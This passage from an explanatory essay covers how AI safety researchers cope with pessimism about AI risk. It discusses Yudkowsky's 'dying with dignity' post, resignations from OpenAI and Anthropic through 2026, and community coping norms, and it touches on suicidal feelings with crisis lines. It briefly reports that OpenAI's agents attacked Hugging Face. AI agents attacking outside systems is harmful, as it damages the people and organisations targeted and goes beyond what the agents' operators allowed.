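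Other readers reacted in the opposite way. One said the post had helped convince them that nobody knew what to do about alignment, so they would try to solve it themselves, starting with four days of thinking. At least one more decided they could no longer leave the problem to the experts.

These readers all received the same pessimistic message, but some were crushed and others got to work, so the message alone did not determine the reaction. But the comments show only how people felt soon after reading. Nobody seems to have checked whether the new recruits were still working on alignment a year later, and anyone who quietly lost interest was unlikely to say so in the thread. A colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI thought the framing would suit some people doing this kind of work and not others.

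The date added to the confusion, because the post ended with a teasing exchange about whether it was an April Fool's joke. A colleague at MIRI, possibly the same one, later posted a clarification approved by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who then led the organisation. Only the title and the final answer in that exchange were jokes. Yudkowsky really was that pessimistic and did find the mindset motivating. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and did not require its researchers to think in these terms.

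The clarification also cited a survey from about a year earlier, which only five MIRI researchers answered. They put the chance of a bad outcome from AI at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Three of the five saw roughly a one in three chance that things would go well, and only two were nearly as pessimistic as Yudkowsky. Soares kept working on the problem while his own estimate of the chance of adequate safeguards rose from 5% in 2014 into double digits after an encouraging conference, and later fell again.

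### Playing to one's outs

Jeffrey Ladish accepted Yudkowsky's strategy, at least for the sake of argument, but disputed the mindset. He pointed out in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (Ladish, 2022) that "dying with dignity" usually refers to terminally ill people who choose to end their lives. The phrase suggests someone peaceful who has accepted the inevitable, and he found it depressing.

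He proposed an idea from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, where an "out" is a card that would still let a losing player win. A player who is far behind will usually lose by trying to limit the damage. It is better to work out which unlikely draws could still win the game and play as though one of them is coming. The player knows that they will probably lose, but they stay alert and keep trying until the game is over.

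Ladish was very confident that "dignity" was a bad frame for him and somewhat confident that "outs" was a good one for people like him, but not very confident that "outs" should replace Yudkowsky's phrase in general. He reported that a leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant talk of failure had hurt their motivation. This is a second-hand account of one person's experience, and Ladish said he didn't know how large the effect was.

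Several readers thought the card game was a poor model. A *Magic* player knows the rules and the contents of their deck, so they can often list every card that would save them. Nobody can do that for AI. A person who says "this is our only chance" may be wrong both that the plan would work and that there are no others. If they then take a large risk, they may ruin possibilities that others were working on. One reader pictured a hundred people each playing to their own outs and getting in each other's way. Another noted that it is much easier to invent a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so this way of thinking could do net harm even if it misled only a few people.

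Ladish agreed that real outs were very hard to find and admitted that he knew of none. He was working on things an out might require, such as finding talented researchers, and hoped that someone else would supply the rest. He thought the shortage of good plans was a bigger problem than the supply of dangerous ones, and he worried that Yudkowsky's framing discouraged people from trying to think of good plans.

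His criticism does not refute one defence of "dignity". When every plan seems to leave the chance of survival at about zero, people can't choose between plans by asking which is most likely to work, but they may still be able to tell which is more honest, careful and serious. One reader suggested that asking which plan is more dignified makes use of that finer judgement. This is a good argument if people's sense of dignity tracks what improves the odds, which is hard to check.

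Playing to one's outs can also wear people down. In *not the end of all value*, the forum writer eternalephemera describes years of treating every future in which alignment fails as worthless and not worth thinking about. This is good discipline in a game, because the player can return to the rest of their life after losing. But when people apply it to their whole lives, they have fewer futures to think about as they lose hope. Someone who puts survival at 5% has in effect written off 95% of what they expect to happen. Eternalephemera calls the result stifling and deadening, and briefly mentions that a person can come to want to end their life if it goes too far. Anyone having suicidal thoughts can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland, or contact a doctor or the local emergency services elsewhere.

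According to the post, when the narrowing becomes too much, some people carry on in the same way, some walk away, and others decide that alignment is easy after all or that very powerful AI will never arrive. People who adopt either of these beliefs may be escaping a feeling by changing an estimate, which Yudkowsky warned about, although people can also become more optimistic for good reasons. Eternalephemera did none of these things and had not found a settled answer. They stayed with the problem without quite knowing why, and thought the next step was to accept more fully that everyone might fail. They also thought that even the worst futures would not be worthless and that the present still counted.

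A climate activist who replied to Yudkowsky's post described a similar problem on a larger scale. Depression, in some cases with suicidal feelings, had left so many fellow activists unable to act that it had become one of the main threats to their campaign. The group responded with training and by asking members what work they could keep up for another decade. They found that optimism was neither necessary nor helpful for the kind of hope that leads people to act. The activist said the approach was working but gave no figures.

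MIRI's course after 2022 shows how a group can lose hope in one plan without giving up. MIRI (2024) reported in its April newsletter that it had become increasingly pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. It made public communication and policy its top priority and continued to support some technical research. A year later, MIRI (2025) still described trends in the field as increasingly pointing to disaster.

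## Leaving the field

In Greenberg's survey, 45% of respondents had at least considered cutting back or leaving. Most people who leave never announce it, but several AI researchers resigned publicly in 2026. Some of them gave reasons that had little to do with catastrophe, though reporters often grouped them together as insiders fleeing one.

People leave for at least four reasons:

- exhaustion, when they can no longer do the work even if they still think it worthwhile
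- loss of hope, when they no longer believe the work can help
- protest, when they object to what their employer is doing and refuse to be part of it
- a judgement that they can do more good somewhere else

Asking what would have persuaded someone to stay helps distinguish the reasons people leave. Six months of rest might have kept an exhausted researcher, and an encouraging result might have kept one who had lost hope. Someone who left in protest would have wanted the company to change course. Outsiders can rarely tell what would have kept someone else, so it is safest to classify departures by the reasons people gave, and to leave them unclassified when people gave none.

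Leaving an employer is different from leaving the field. Some of the people who resigned most publicly went straight to another AI company, and others had never worked on safety.

### Earlier departures

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. According to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he had thought general AI was decades away and was shortening that estimate. He put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 to 20%.

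A year later, OpenAI lost both leaders of its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very powerful AI from doing harm. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, resigned amid disputes over how much priority safety should have. Jan Leike wrote when he left that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". By August 2024 Sutskever had founded his own company, Safe Superintelligence, and Leike was working at Anthropic, as Fortune (2024) reported. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, had just joined Anthropic too.

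Leike's departure was a protest, and he presumably also thought he could do more at Anthropic. None of the three gave up on AI. At the time, a researcher who distrusted one company could still move to another that seemed more careful.

### Three departures in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma led the Safeguards Research team at Anthropic. On 9 February 2026 he posted the resignation letter he had sent to colleagues, in which he warned that "the world is in peril". He did not specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The closest he came to a reason was saying that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

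Sharma doesn't name any decision in this remark that Anthropic should have made differently, although it sounds like a protest. His letter also praised the company and listed work he was proud of, which suggests he didn't think his work had been useless. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* reported that this work included research on sycophancy (chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear) and defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, which his team had put into production.

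He wrote that it was time to move on and ended the letter with a poem. PC Gamer called it one of the wackiest letters its readers would ever see. Axios reported that he was leaving in part to write poetry about "the place we find ourselves", so perhaps he thought poetry was now the better use of his time. But he may equally have been tired or wanted a different life, so his case is best left unclassified.

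Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in the same week because, she said in the *New York Times*, she had "deep reservations about OpenAI's strategy" on advertising. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs about God, and Hitzig feared that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate users in ways nobody knows how to prevent. BBC News reported that she also thought the company might already be weakening its principles to keep people using the product.

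Hitzig was protesting a business decision, and a person could share all of Hitzig's objections while believing that AI will never threaten anyone's survival. Yet CNN's *AI researchers are sounding the alarm on their way out the door* (2026) opened with Sharma's and Hitzig's warnings and described both as part of one wave. Entrepreneur's headline attributed the warning that the world was in peril to researchers in the plural, although the phrase was Sharma's. Treating the whole wave as evidence of despair about extinction would therefore misrepresent Hitzig's objections.

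The clearest case of exhaustion is Hieu Pham, who left OpenAI after a little over seven months. In his farewell post he described himself as "burnt out", something he had never expected to say. He had once scoffed at the idea of deteriorating mental health, but now called it "real, miserable, scary, and dangerous". He planned to take a break from the leading AI companies and get treatment in Vietnam, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnamese AI researcher Pham Hy Hieu leaves OpenAI citing burnout* (2026).

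Pham blamed his burnout on intense work pressure, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employee Quits Due To "Scary" And "Dangerous" Mental Health Toll*, though about two weeks before he resigned he had posted that he finally felt "the existential threat that AI is posing". He had come to OpenAI from Elon Musk's company xAI, which gave him technical tasks before his official start date in August 2024. He helped develop the Grok-3 model there, on a schedule that he said took up a great deal of the staff's time. That workload could exhaust someone who had no worries about AI.

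Lecourrier.vn's *De la Silicon Valley à Techcombank* (2026) reported that Pham had joined Techcombank, a Vietnamese bank, by late September. He had left the AI companies but continued to work on technology, though his new job does not show how well he had recovered.

In July, Lilian Weng, who had once led safety work at OpenAI, stepped down from the start-up Thinking Machines, citing stress and illness. Within days she rejoined OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems (Constantin, 2026, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*). This would be an odd choice of job if thinking about advanced AI had made her ill. Her previous position seems the likelier source of the stress, although people sometimes give health as a tactful reason for leaving.

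### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X on Tuesday 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. This date comes from the Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), which includes an AFP interview with him. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) dates the post to Monday, which is probably a mistake. The copy of the post in Harici's *Researcher quits Anthropic and warns AI firms gamble with lives* (2026) is dated 9 September, most likely because it was already Wednesday in Turkey, where Harici publishes.

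Accounts of his experience differ as well. Coxon wrote that he had spent the last three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. AFP reported that he spent three years at OpenAI and then a few months at Anthropic, while Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described him as a low-level Anthropic employee "for all of four months". According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026. So he had about three years' experience in all, the last four months of it at Anthropic.

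Coxon chose Anthropic because he believed it was more open about safety, much the same reason that people had left OpenAI in 2024. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, he took his worries to his managers. He thought about moving to a safety role, but decided that "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race". Before resigning he met Daniel Kokotajlo, a former colleague at OpenAI, who told him that leaving was the right decision.

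Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said senior staff were cautious in public but voiced the same fears in private. According to *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026), he told WIRED that some colleagues called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not really grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly.

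In November, two months after leaving Anthropic, he accused the company of planning to start recursive self-improvement as early as 2027. He thought this could compress decades of AI research into months, and that highly dangerous systems could exist by the end of 2027. This is one former employee's account of the company's intentions.

Some of his other remarks were much milder than "gambling with our lives". He told WIRED that, of his two employers, Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" and was not currently cutting corners on safety. He told CNN that today's AI did not threaten civilisation. These statements can be reconciled with his charge that neither company was acting responsibly if he thinks that taking part in the race is irresponsible, however carefully a company behaves for now. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) he said that a company under pressure to race has to cut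 corners eventually, and that paranoia about OpenAI and China helped people justify pushing ahead.

His resignation was therefore mainly a protest. By November he also believed he could do more elsewhere. He said he would ideally do safety research, but there was not enough time for it and only political action would slow the companies down. He had lost hope in one way of preventing a catastrophe and moved to another, much as MIRI did when it put policy ahead of technical research. He testified at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October and argued for some kind of slowdown at the frontier, as News.at's *KI-Experte erneuert Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026) reported. He now plans to work for a non-profit organisation.

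At both companies, Coxon worked on making models more capable. He began to work publicly on AI risk only after he resigned, so it is a little misleading to say that he left the field.

A safety employee at OpenAI also resigned in protest around the time of the hearing. According to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026), the employee argued that a culture focused on rapid development made failures more likely.

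### Staying with the same belief

Evan Hubinger replied to Coxon's post the next day. He gave his estimate of more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He went on working there. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that developers continue despite the risk partly because of commercial incentives and partly because they think less responsible developers would otherwise get ahead. He said current methods can nudge an AI towards better behaviour but cannot reliably align it. The plan, so far as there is one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training that they can align their successors better than people can align today's models. He does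 safety research at Anthropic because he hopes it will make extinction less likely.

Coxon and Marks agree about nearly all the facts but disagree about what one person should do. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* called the situation a trap, because everyone involved seems to believe in the danger and nobody believes they can stop alone.

Someone deciding whether to do safety research inside a company can set it out as a comparison. Staying is better if

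(risk the research removes) − (risk their presence adds) > (risk they would remove elsewhere)

A safety researcher at an AI company can raise the risk of catastrophe by helping the company move faster or seem safer than it is. Suppose their research would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.002 percentage points, their presence would raise it by 0.001, and they could lower it by 0.0005 in another job. Staying is better, because it lowers the risk by 0.001 points overall. If their presence raised the risk by 0.0018 points instead, staying would lower it by only 0.0002, and they should leave.

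These numbers are invented and nobody can measure the real ones, but the comparison doesn't include the researcher's overall probability of doom. Two people can both put the chance of extinction at 10%, and one can sincerely choose to resign while the other sincerely chooses to stay. The comparison also depends on the job. Coxon's pretraining work made models more capable and had little direct safety benefit, so his case for leaving it was stronger than Hubinger's would be. It is harder to judge whether he was right to turn down the safety role.

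Coxon replies to those who stay that a safety team helps its company race. Customers, investors and recruits will find it easier to accept what a company is doing if it can say that excellent people are working on the danger. He also asked researchers not to use "it's happening anyway" as a reason to put their heads down. If the staff of every company reason that a rival would do the same thing, they all continue, even if most would prefer to stop.

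Those who stay can reply that the race is real whether or not they take part. If Anthropic's most worried researchers left, the company would still exist, and less worried people would probably run its safety work. The economist Albert Hirschman argued more generally in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, so it loses the members who would have complained most effectively.

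This reply is stronger for safety researchers who stay and complain than for those who stay and say nothing. In July 2026, staff at several leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg counted more than 1,100 signatures and Nolan more than 1,300. Marks, who signed the letter, wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down".

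Resigning and staying helped each other in this case, though the public could see them as opposed. Coxon's resignation gave Hubinger and Marks a reason to speak, and their replies made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee. Lichtenberg lists Hubinger's support first among the things that set this episode apart from earlier ones. Nolan described Coxon as calling on other employees to follow his lead, but in the passage she quotes he asked them to "call for different conditions", which they could do without resigning.

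Outsiders have been less patient with those who stay. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, was more shocked by Hubinger's reply than by Coxon's resignation. The objection is that nobody should help build something they think has a one in ten chance of killing everyone, and that "someone else would do it" is a poor defence of conduct that would otherwise be plainly wrong. The comparison above doesn't address this objection because it covers only consequences. Someone who thinks it is wrong to take part in some things, whatever the results, could accept every number in the comparison and still resign.

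Anthropic went public in November 2026 and ended its first day of trading worth $1.3 trillion. Employees with shares therefore also had a strong financial reason to stay, which makes their argument for staying harder to trust but doesn't make it wrong.

Anthropic told WIRED that legally enforceable ways for rival companies to coordinate could help, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace within days of the resignation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed. By the autumn, most of the people in this argument said they wanted the race to slow down, but they still disagreed about whether to keep building in the meantime.

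### Objections to Coxon's warning

Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and was not in charge of anything, and some critics thought him too junior to be taken seriously. But his central claim was about what his colleagues believed, which a junior employee can report. Hubinger, Marks and Benton all confirmed it, and Marks added that more senior employees were generally more worried. Their agreement shows that the belief is sincere and fairly common at Anthropic, but not that it is correct.

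Others complained that Coxon had offered no evidence. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted this would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News pointed out that Coxon had revealed no private information about either company. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, largely agreed. She wanted screenshots, emails, and examples of leaders ignoring warning signs, and she thought the post was more likely to create anxiety than change.

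Coxon objected to a strategy that the companies describe openly, and did not claim to be exposing a secret. The most alarming recent event, the attack on Hugging Face, was also already public. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, so he had no emails to publish showing that it had.

Forlini was too harsh on himself when he wrote that he offered no way forward. In his thread, he suggested that the attack had made agreements on pacing between US companies more feasible, and he raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, which CTech's *Gambling with our lives* also reported. He later told WIRED that Anthropic and OpenAI could begin by agreeing to restrict recursive self-improvement. These ideas lacked detail, and there is no broad agreement about where such limits should be. Still, Forlini was right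 that a regulator would find it easier to act on a specific example than on a general warning.

Forlini's prediction about anxiety was probably accurate for many readers. A friend who reports on arts and culture asked her in a group chat what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". She had no good answer, because Coxon had addressed his main appeal to AI researchers. For most other people, his post was frightening news they could do little about, the kind that Greenberg advises anxious people to check less often.

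Politicians did respond. Within about two days Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who strongly favours competing with China on AI, called the risk "scary as hell". The Democratic senator Chris Murphy described the companies as being in a "blind race to build a death machine first", and Congressman Ted Lieu renewed his campaign for an AI "kill switch". Statements like these are much easier to make than laws, so it is too early to say that Lorenz and Forlini were wrong about what vague warnings achieve.

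Cynics suspect that such warnings are marketing, since claiming that a product could end the world makes it sound powerful. Coxon denied this in his post. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios.

Forlini thought this protected him from the charge of profiting from AI while telling others not to, but it did so only partly, because he still owned shares in OpenAI. These may become very valuable if the company lists on the stock market in 2027 as planned. At Stanford University on 9 November he called the stake "blood money" but kept it, explaining, "I like money, bro." People mocked him on social media, and a few days later he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations, without saying which.

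The episode was embarrassing, but it is weak evidence that he had invented the warning. If governments slowed the AI companies down, as he wanted, his OpenAI shares would probably lose value. If he keeps his promise, he will not profit either way.

Some replies to his post disputed the danger, arguing for example that a text-prediction program that became conscious would not wipe out a species hundreds of thousands of years old. Coxon's warning did not depend on consciousness, and it was not about today's chatbots, which he told AFP "are not the final form". A more serious objection is that current methods will never lead to the kind of system he fears, which is why some researchers put the risk near zero. His resignation can't settle that disagreement, since people can give up a great deal for a mistaken belief.

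By late November the attention had taken a toll on Coxon. AFP's reporter noticed that he occasionally stared into space. He said he felt fine, and that he was more scared about the state of the world than troubled by the upheaval in his own life.

### Why public resignations are a biased sample

Nobody has counted how many people leave AI safety each year or asked a representative sample of them why. Outsiders mostly see public letters, and people who resign in protest have the most reason to write them because they want people to know they object to a company's conduct. People who leave exhausted usually want to be left alone, and may worry that future employers will read about it. Pham was unusual in speaking openly about exhaustion.

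Published letters can give a misleading picture of why people leave the field. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 people leave in a year: 110 because they never found a job in the field, 50 from exhaustion, 20 because they lost hope, 15 because they think they can do more elsewhere and 5 in protest. If four of the protesters publish their reasons, along with one exhausted person and one who thought they could do more elsewhere, two-thirds of the six letters are protests, although protesters were only 2.5% of those who left. None of the letters mentions a loss of hope.

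Pay and contracts also affect who speaks out. Most researchers who have resigned over safety did so after years in the job, when their shares had presumably vested, so someone who wants to protest may wait until they can afford to leave. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing staff choose between promising not to criticise the company and risking shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the threat after the report, but some people who had left before then may have kept quiet because of it.

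Even among public letters, a few get nearly all the attention. Sharma's had about one million views in its first 48 hours, Leike's has had 6.1 million, and Coxon's had more than 100 million within days. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's and attributes much of the difference in attention to timing. By September 2026 many Americans were already angry about data centres, and 64% of respondents to one poll opposed building them quickly. Once a post has spread widely, more people take it seriously because they keep seeing it, whether its warning is true or false. The most famous resignation is therefore an imperfect guide to the mood of AI researchers, because its fame depended partly on public concerns such as electricity prices.

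Accounts of people leaving the field are least likely to include those who never found a job in AI safety, since they had no position to resign from. One of Ivanov's clients, a graduate, settled for other work after a run of rejections. Others may never learn whether such a person was exhausted, had lost hope, or had sensibly decided to do something else.

People who give up after being rejected may be the largest group to leave the field. If a fellowship accepts 5% of its applicants, it rejects nineteen people for every one it admits, though many of those nineteen apply again or find another way in. MATS has reported how many of its alumni stay in AI safety, but there is no similar figure for the people it rejected.

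## The coping norms the community has debated

Most people who find AI risk hard to live with don't resign over it, and for years community members have written one another advice on how to carry on. Much of this advice consists of coping norms, which are rules about how people should feel, rest, talk or work while they believe that a catastrophe may be near. Nearly every norm has critics within the community.

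### Judge yourself by effort

Duncan Sabien thinks it frighteningly likely that he will die before his child turns twelve. In *A Way to Be Okay* (2023), he explains why he can still enjoy his life. He starts from a theory that people are all right only when they have a plan and expect it to succeed. According to the theory, people who lose that expectation become depressed, search frantically for another plan, or deceive themselves. A small private group developed the theory, and Sabien knows it mostly second-hand. He knows of no good published account, so it is best treated as a hunch.

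If the theory is right, anyone whose plan requires them to be alive in thirty years has good reason to feel bad about AI. Sabien recommends a plan that depends only on the person who makes it, which is to do the best they can with what they have. He used to give children similar advice. A child who can't feel settled until their parents admit they were unfair may wait forever, but can choose a different goal.

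"The best they can" could easily become a demand for endless work. Sabien tries to prevent this with the idea of a fabricated option, a choice that seems to have been available but never was. A researcher who was worn out on Sunday and imagines they could have worked all day has not failed, because working all day was never possible. He adds that many people need the opposite lesson, since they blame circumstances for everything.

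Gretta Duleba, who helps people with relationship and sexual problems, wrote a companion essay at the same time, *Another Way to Be Okay* (Duleba, 2023). She advises people to act on what they can control and accept what they can't. Accepting a loss includes grieving for it, and she describes how she does this. She pictures in detail the future she had hoped for, reminds herself that it was only ever a prediction, and compares it with the future she now expects. She lets the anger and sadness rise and subside, then drinks some water and gets on with her day. She expects to do this many times. Duleba has also given the advice as a speech, *For every ailment under the sun*, written for Secular Solstice, a winter gathering popular with rationalists.

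The most searching objection came from Sabien's spouse, Logan Strohl, who thought the essay sounded self-deceptive. Strohl cited the philosopher Søren Kierkegaard's story of a man who loves a princess he can never marry. The man could decide that such love is foolish and that a rich brewer's widow would do just as well, or he could go on loving the princess while accepting that he will never have her, which Kierkegaard calls infinite resignation. Strohl worried that someone who stops hoping for survival and settles for having tried hard is like the man who chooses the widow.

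Sabien conceded that he was "actually just wrong here" and that people should be prepared for infinite resignation. That makes the norm more defensible, because people can then judge their own conduct separately from the outcome. Someone who expects extinction can believe they acted well without pretending that extinction would be fine.

Understanding this doesn't bring immediate relief. One reader agreed with most of the essay and wrote, "I am still not okay." He envied his wife, who had never heard of these ideas, and he had begun to resent AI researchers and the founders of MIRI who had declared defeat. Another reader had been trying to grieve for two years and clearly hadn't finished. Small rituals with other people had helped him most, including two winter gatherings in the woods with about ten friends. A third estimated that the process had taken three years, although half the progress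 came in a month or two of deliberate effort.

The norm could also make people content with ineffective work. Suppose a tester spends two years on an evaluation that nobody uses. Because she has tried hard, she may feel at peace and have little reason to ask whether she should have stopped after six months. Sabien would answer that doing one's best includes choosing well. But people are poor judges of their own choices, so anyone who adopts this norm probably also needs a colleague who will tell them when a project isn't working.

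### Drop the alarm

Valentine, who helped to run the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that taught reasoning skills, had a terrible time in rationalist circles in 2015 and 2016. He became severely depressed and came close to suicide. In a LessWrong post written soon after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, he offered a way out to others who felt as he had. His argument was roughly this:

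1. A racing heart and quick breathing prepare the body for action within minutes.
2. Nothing that a frightened reader does about AI in the next few minutes will decide whether they survive.
3. So a person whose heart races at the thought of AI is misperceiving their situation.
4. The fear comes from an older inner pain, which the person covers up by thinking about AI, much as an alcoholic covers up pain by drinking.

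Valentine, who did not deny that AI is dangerous, advised people to notice when thoughts about AI come up, pause for a few seconds, pay attention to their feet and breathing, and then carry on. He said to do this gently and expect it to take a long time.

One reader challenged the claim about minutes with a puzzle. A person locked in a room will die of thirst in a few days unless they open a five-digit combination lock. Each attempt takes a second, so trying all 100,000 combinations would take nearly 28 hours. The prisoner must act to survive, but not in the next few minutes. Another reader replied that a pounding heart still wouldn't help, because the prisoner needs to be steady and methodical, and panic would make them lose count. This reply seems right, and it fits Rodriguez's description of fear as an alarm suited to short bursts of action.

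But it doesn't support the claim about inner pain. A mother whose child is in intensive care may lie awake with a racing heart though she can do nothing. Her alarm is useless, but it doesn't take a hidden cause to explain it. Several readers also said Valentine's description did not match them at all, although they too thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity. Others complained that he had made his theory impossible to dispute, because he could treat any objection as another symptom. One pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a baseball fan is addicted to the suffering and should stop caring about their team.

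Valentine went further and said there was basically no point in working on AI risk until you had dissolved this pattern, or could at least see it starting and reliably stop it. One reader agreed that deep fear often leads to bad decisions but thought this was far too strict, because people at every stage of coming to terms with their emotions have done good and important work, and almost nobody has waited until they were healed. Another reader, who already limited their exposure to the subject and shared Valentine's belief in the value of attention to the body, felt awful and helpless while reading and had to stop. They thought he was replacing one rigid rule with another.

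One commenter suggested testing part of this by giving the same research problem to a group of frightened people and a group of calm ones to see which made more progress. Nobody seems to have tried it.

Therapists outside the community give a milder version of the same advice. CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026) features Jenny and Justin Matthews, married therapists who had seen more clients worried about AI. They advise people to limit how much they read about AI and to notice whether they are reading out of curiosity or fear. For people with chest tightness or trouble breathing, Jenny Matthews suggests naming five things they can see, four they can feel, three they can hear, two they can smell and one they can taste.

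In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) says he thinks the community has spent about two decades trying to frighten people into action. He argues that this makes sense in a burning house, but not in one that is sinking into quicksand over decades, because everyone will end up exhausted and still trapped. He is willing to let the current effort run its course, but if the situation in 2028 feels much as it did in June 2025, he wants the whole community to pause and seriously reconsider its focus on doom.

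The first reply objected to the date. Most people with short timelines the commenter knew expected the decisive period to be around 2032 to 2037, so a quiet 2028 would not contradict them. It would also prove little. For example, with invented numbers, if the chance of a quiet 2028 is 85% when the alarm is well founded and 98% when it is mostly projected pain, someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely would move only to about 54% for projection. The events of 2026 also make it harder to say that the situation feels "basically" as it did in mid-2025, and Valentine admitted that he couldn't define the phrase precisely.

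He also recognised that his theory about hidden pain is hard to disprove, and that people who are sure of their assessment of AI could reasonably ignore it. His point about exhaustion is stronger, and doesn't depend on the theory or the date.

### Step back if you are too stressed

In a June 2023 forum post, *If you are too stressed, walk away from the front lines*, Duleba argues that a person who is constantly distressed may contribute little to AI safety and is suffering greatly for it. She explicitly gives readers permission to do something else. Her counselling does nothing to prevent an AI catastrophe, but she finds meaning in making life a little better for however long it lasts.

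The reader who envied his wife's ignorance went further, deciding to cut himself off from LessWrong and suggesting that anyone who wasn't going to solve alignment should consider doing the same. Another reader strongly disagreed because they deeply disliked feeling better by not seeing what is true. But a person can stop reading a forum without adopting a false belief. He still knows the argument and can return to it later.

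A stronger objection is that people often misjudge whether they are suited to the work. *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*, a LessWrong post from November 2022, criticised the habit of sorting people by research ability and sending the weaker ones to other tasks, on the grounds that people can improve. A nervous student who hears "step back if you aren't suited" may leave after one bad term, although a supervisor might have seen promise. Someone under severe stress has good reason to rest, but little reason to conclude that they will never be good at the work.

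Stepping back also doesn't always bring relief. Some of Greenberg's respondents felt better once they had started working on a problem. In *uncertainty about my impact used to cause tons of anxiety*, the writer describes being tormented by the thought that nothing they did could help. They kept comparing their hard work with an imagined life in which they gave up and had fun. Then they realised that they would keep trying even with basically no hope, and couldn't be happy otherwise. The imagined life stopped tempting them, which they found liberating.

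Members disagree about whether this sense of having no choice is healthy. One of Valentine's readers noticed that many people who work on AI risk seem driven by fear, and wished there were more of the grounded, playful people who did the work because they thought it was the best thing they could do. By that standard, people should work on AI safety from enthusiasm and leave if they feel only obligation. The writer who was relieved to have no alternative is a counterexample, since commitment made them calmer. But ruling out leaving is dangerous for someone who may later become ill and need to leave.

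People can also step back without leaving entirely. The reader who had to stop reading Valentine's post keeps some clients whose problems have nothing to do with existential risk, partly to stay grounded. This takes some working time, but it preserves the option of leaving and doesn't require anyone to decide at 22 whether they belong in the field.

### Keep living an ordinary life

Valentine lists remarks he hears in the community, including that there is no point in saving for retirement and that it may be unethical to have children who probably won't grow up. Some people act on such beliefs. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, told *The Atlantic* in August 2025 that he was not putting money into his retirement account because he didn't expect the world to be around. That month *Forbes* reported that Alice Blair, who started at MIT in 2023, had left because she feared she might not live to graduate.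 She became a technical writer at the non-profit Center for AI Safety.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, argued against most decisions based on expecting an early death from AI in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, published in March 2023. He recalled that RAND Corporation staff who planned for nuclear war did not pay into their pensions because they expected to die first. He thought worried people should still save nearly as much as they otherwise would, and have children if they wanted them. He reasoned that ordinary life is worth living even if it ends early, and that people whose predictions turn out to be wrong will need their money and friends.

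A simple model shows how far a forecast should change a person's savings. Suppose someone has a sum of money to divide between now and old age, and each extra dollar matters less the more they already have. Let *p* be the chance that money will still be useful to them in old age. With the logarithmic function that economists often use for the value of spending, and with no interest, the best share to save is

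share saved = *p* / (1 + *p*)

If money will certainly be useful, they should save half. If the chance is 90%, they should save about 47%, and if it is 50%, a third. A person who thinks there is an even chance that AI will make savings pointless, whether through extinction or extraordinary wealth, should therefore save a third less than they otherwise would. If someone like Soares puts the chance that money will be useful near zero, he is acting consistently by saving almost nothing. That choice depends on the estimate being right, and the estimate may change after it is too late to catch up on saving.

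Decisions that people can't reverse call for more caution than decisions about savings. A student who takes a year's leave to work on AI safety can usually go back, but one who cuts ties with the university may not be able to. Waiting to have children can also be irreversible, even if it looks cautious, because a couple who wait eight years may no longer be able to have them.

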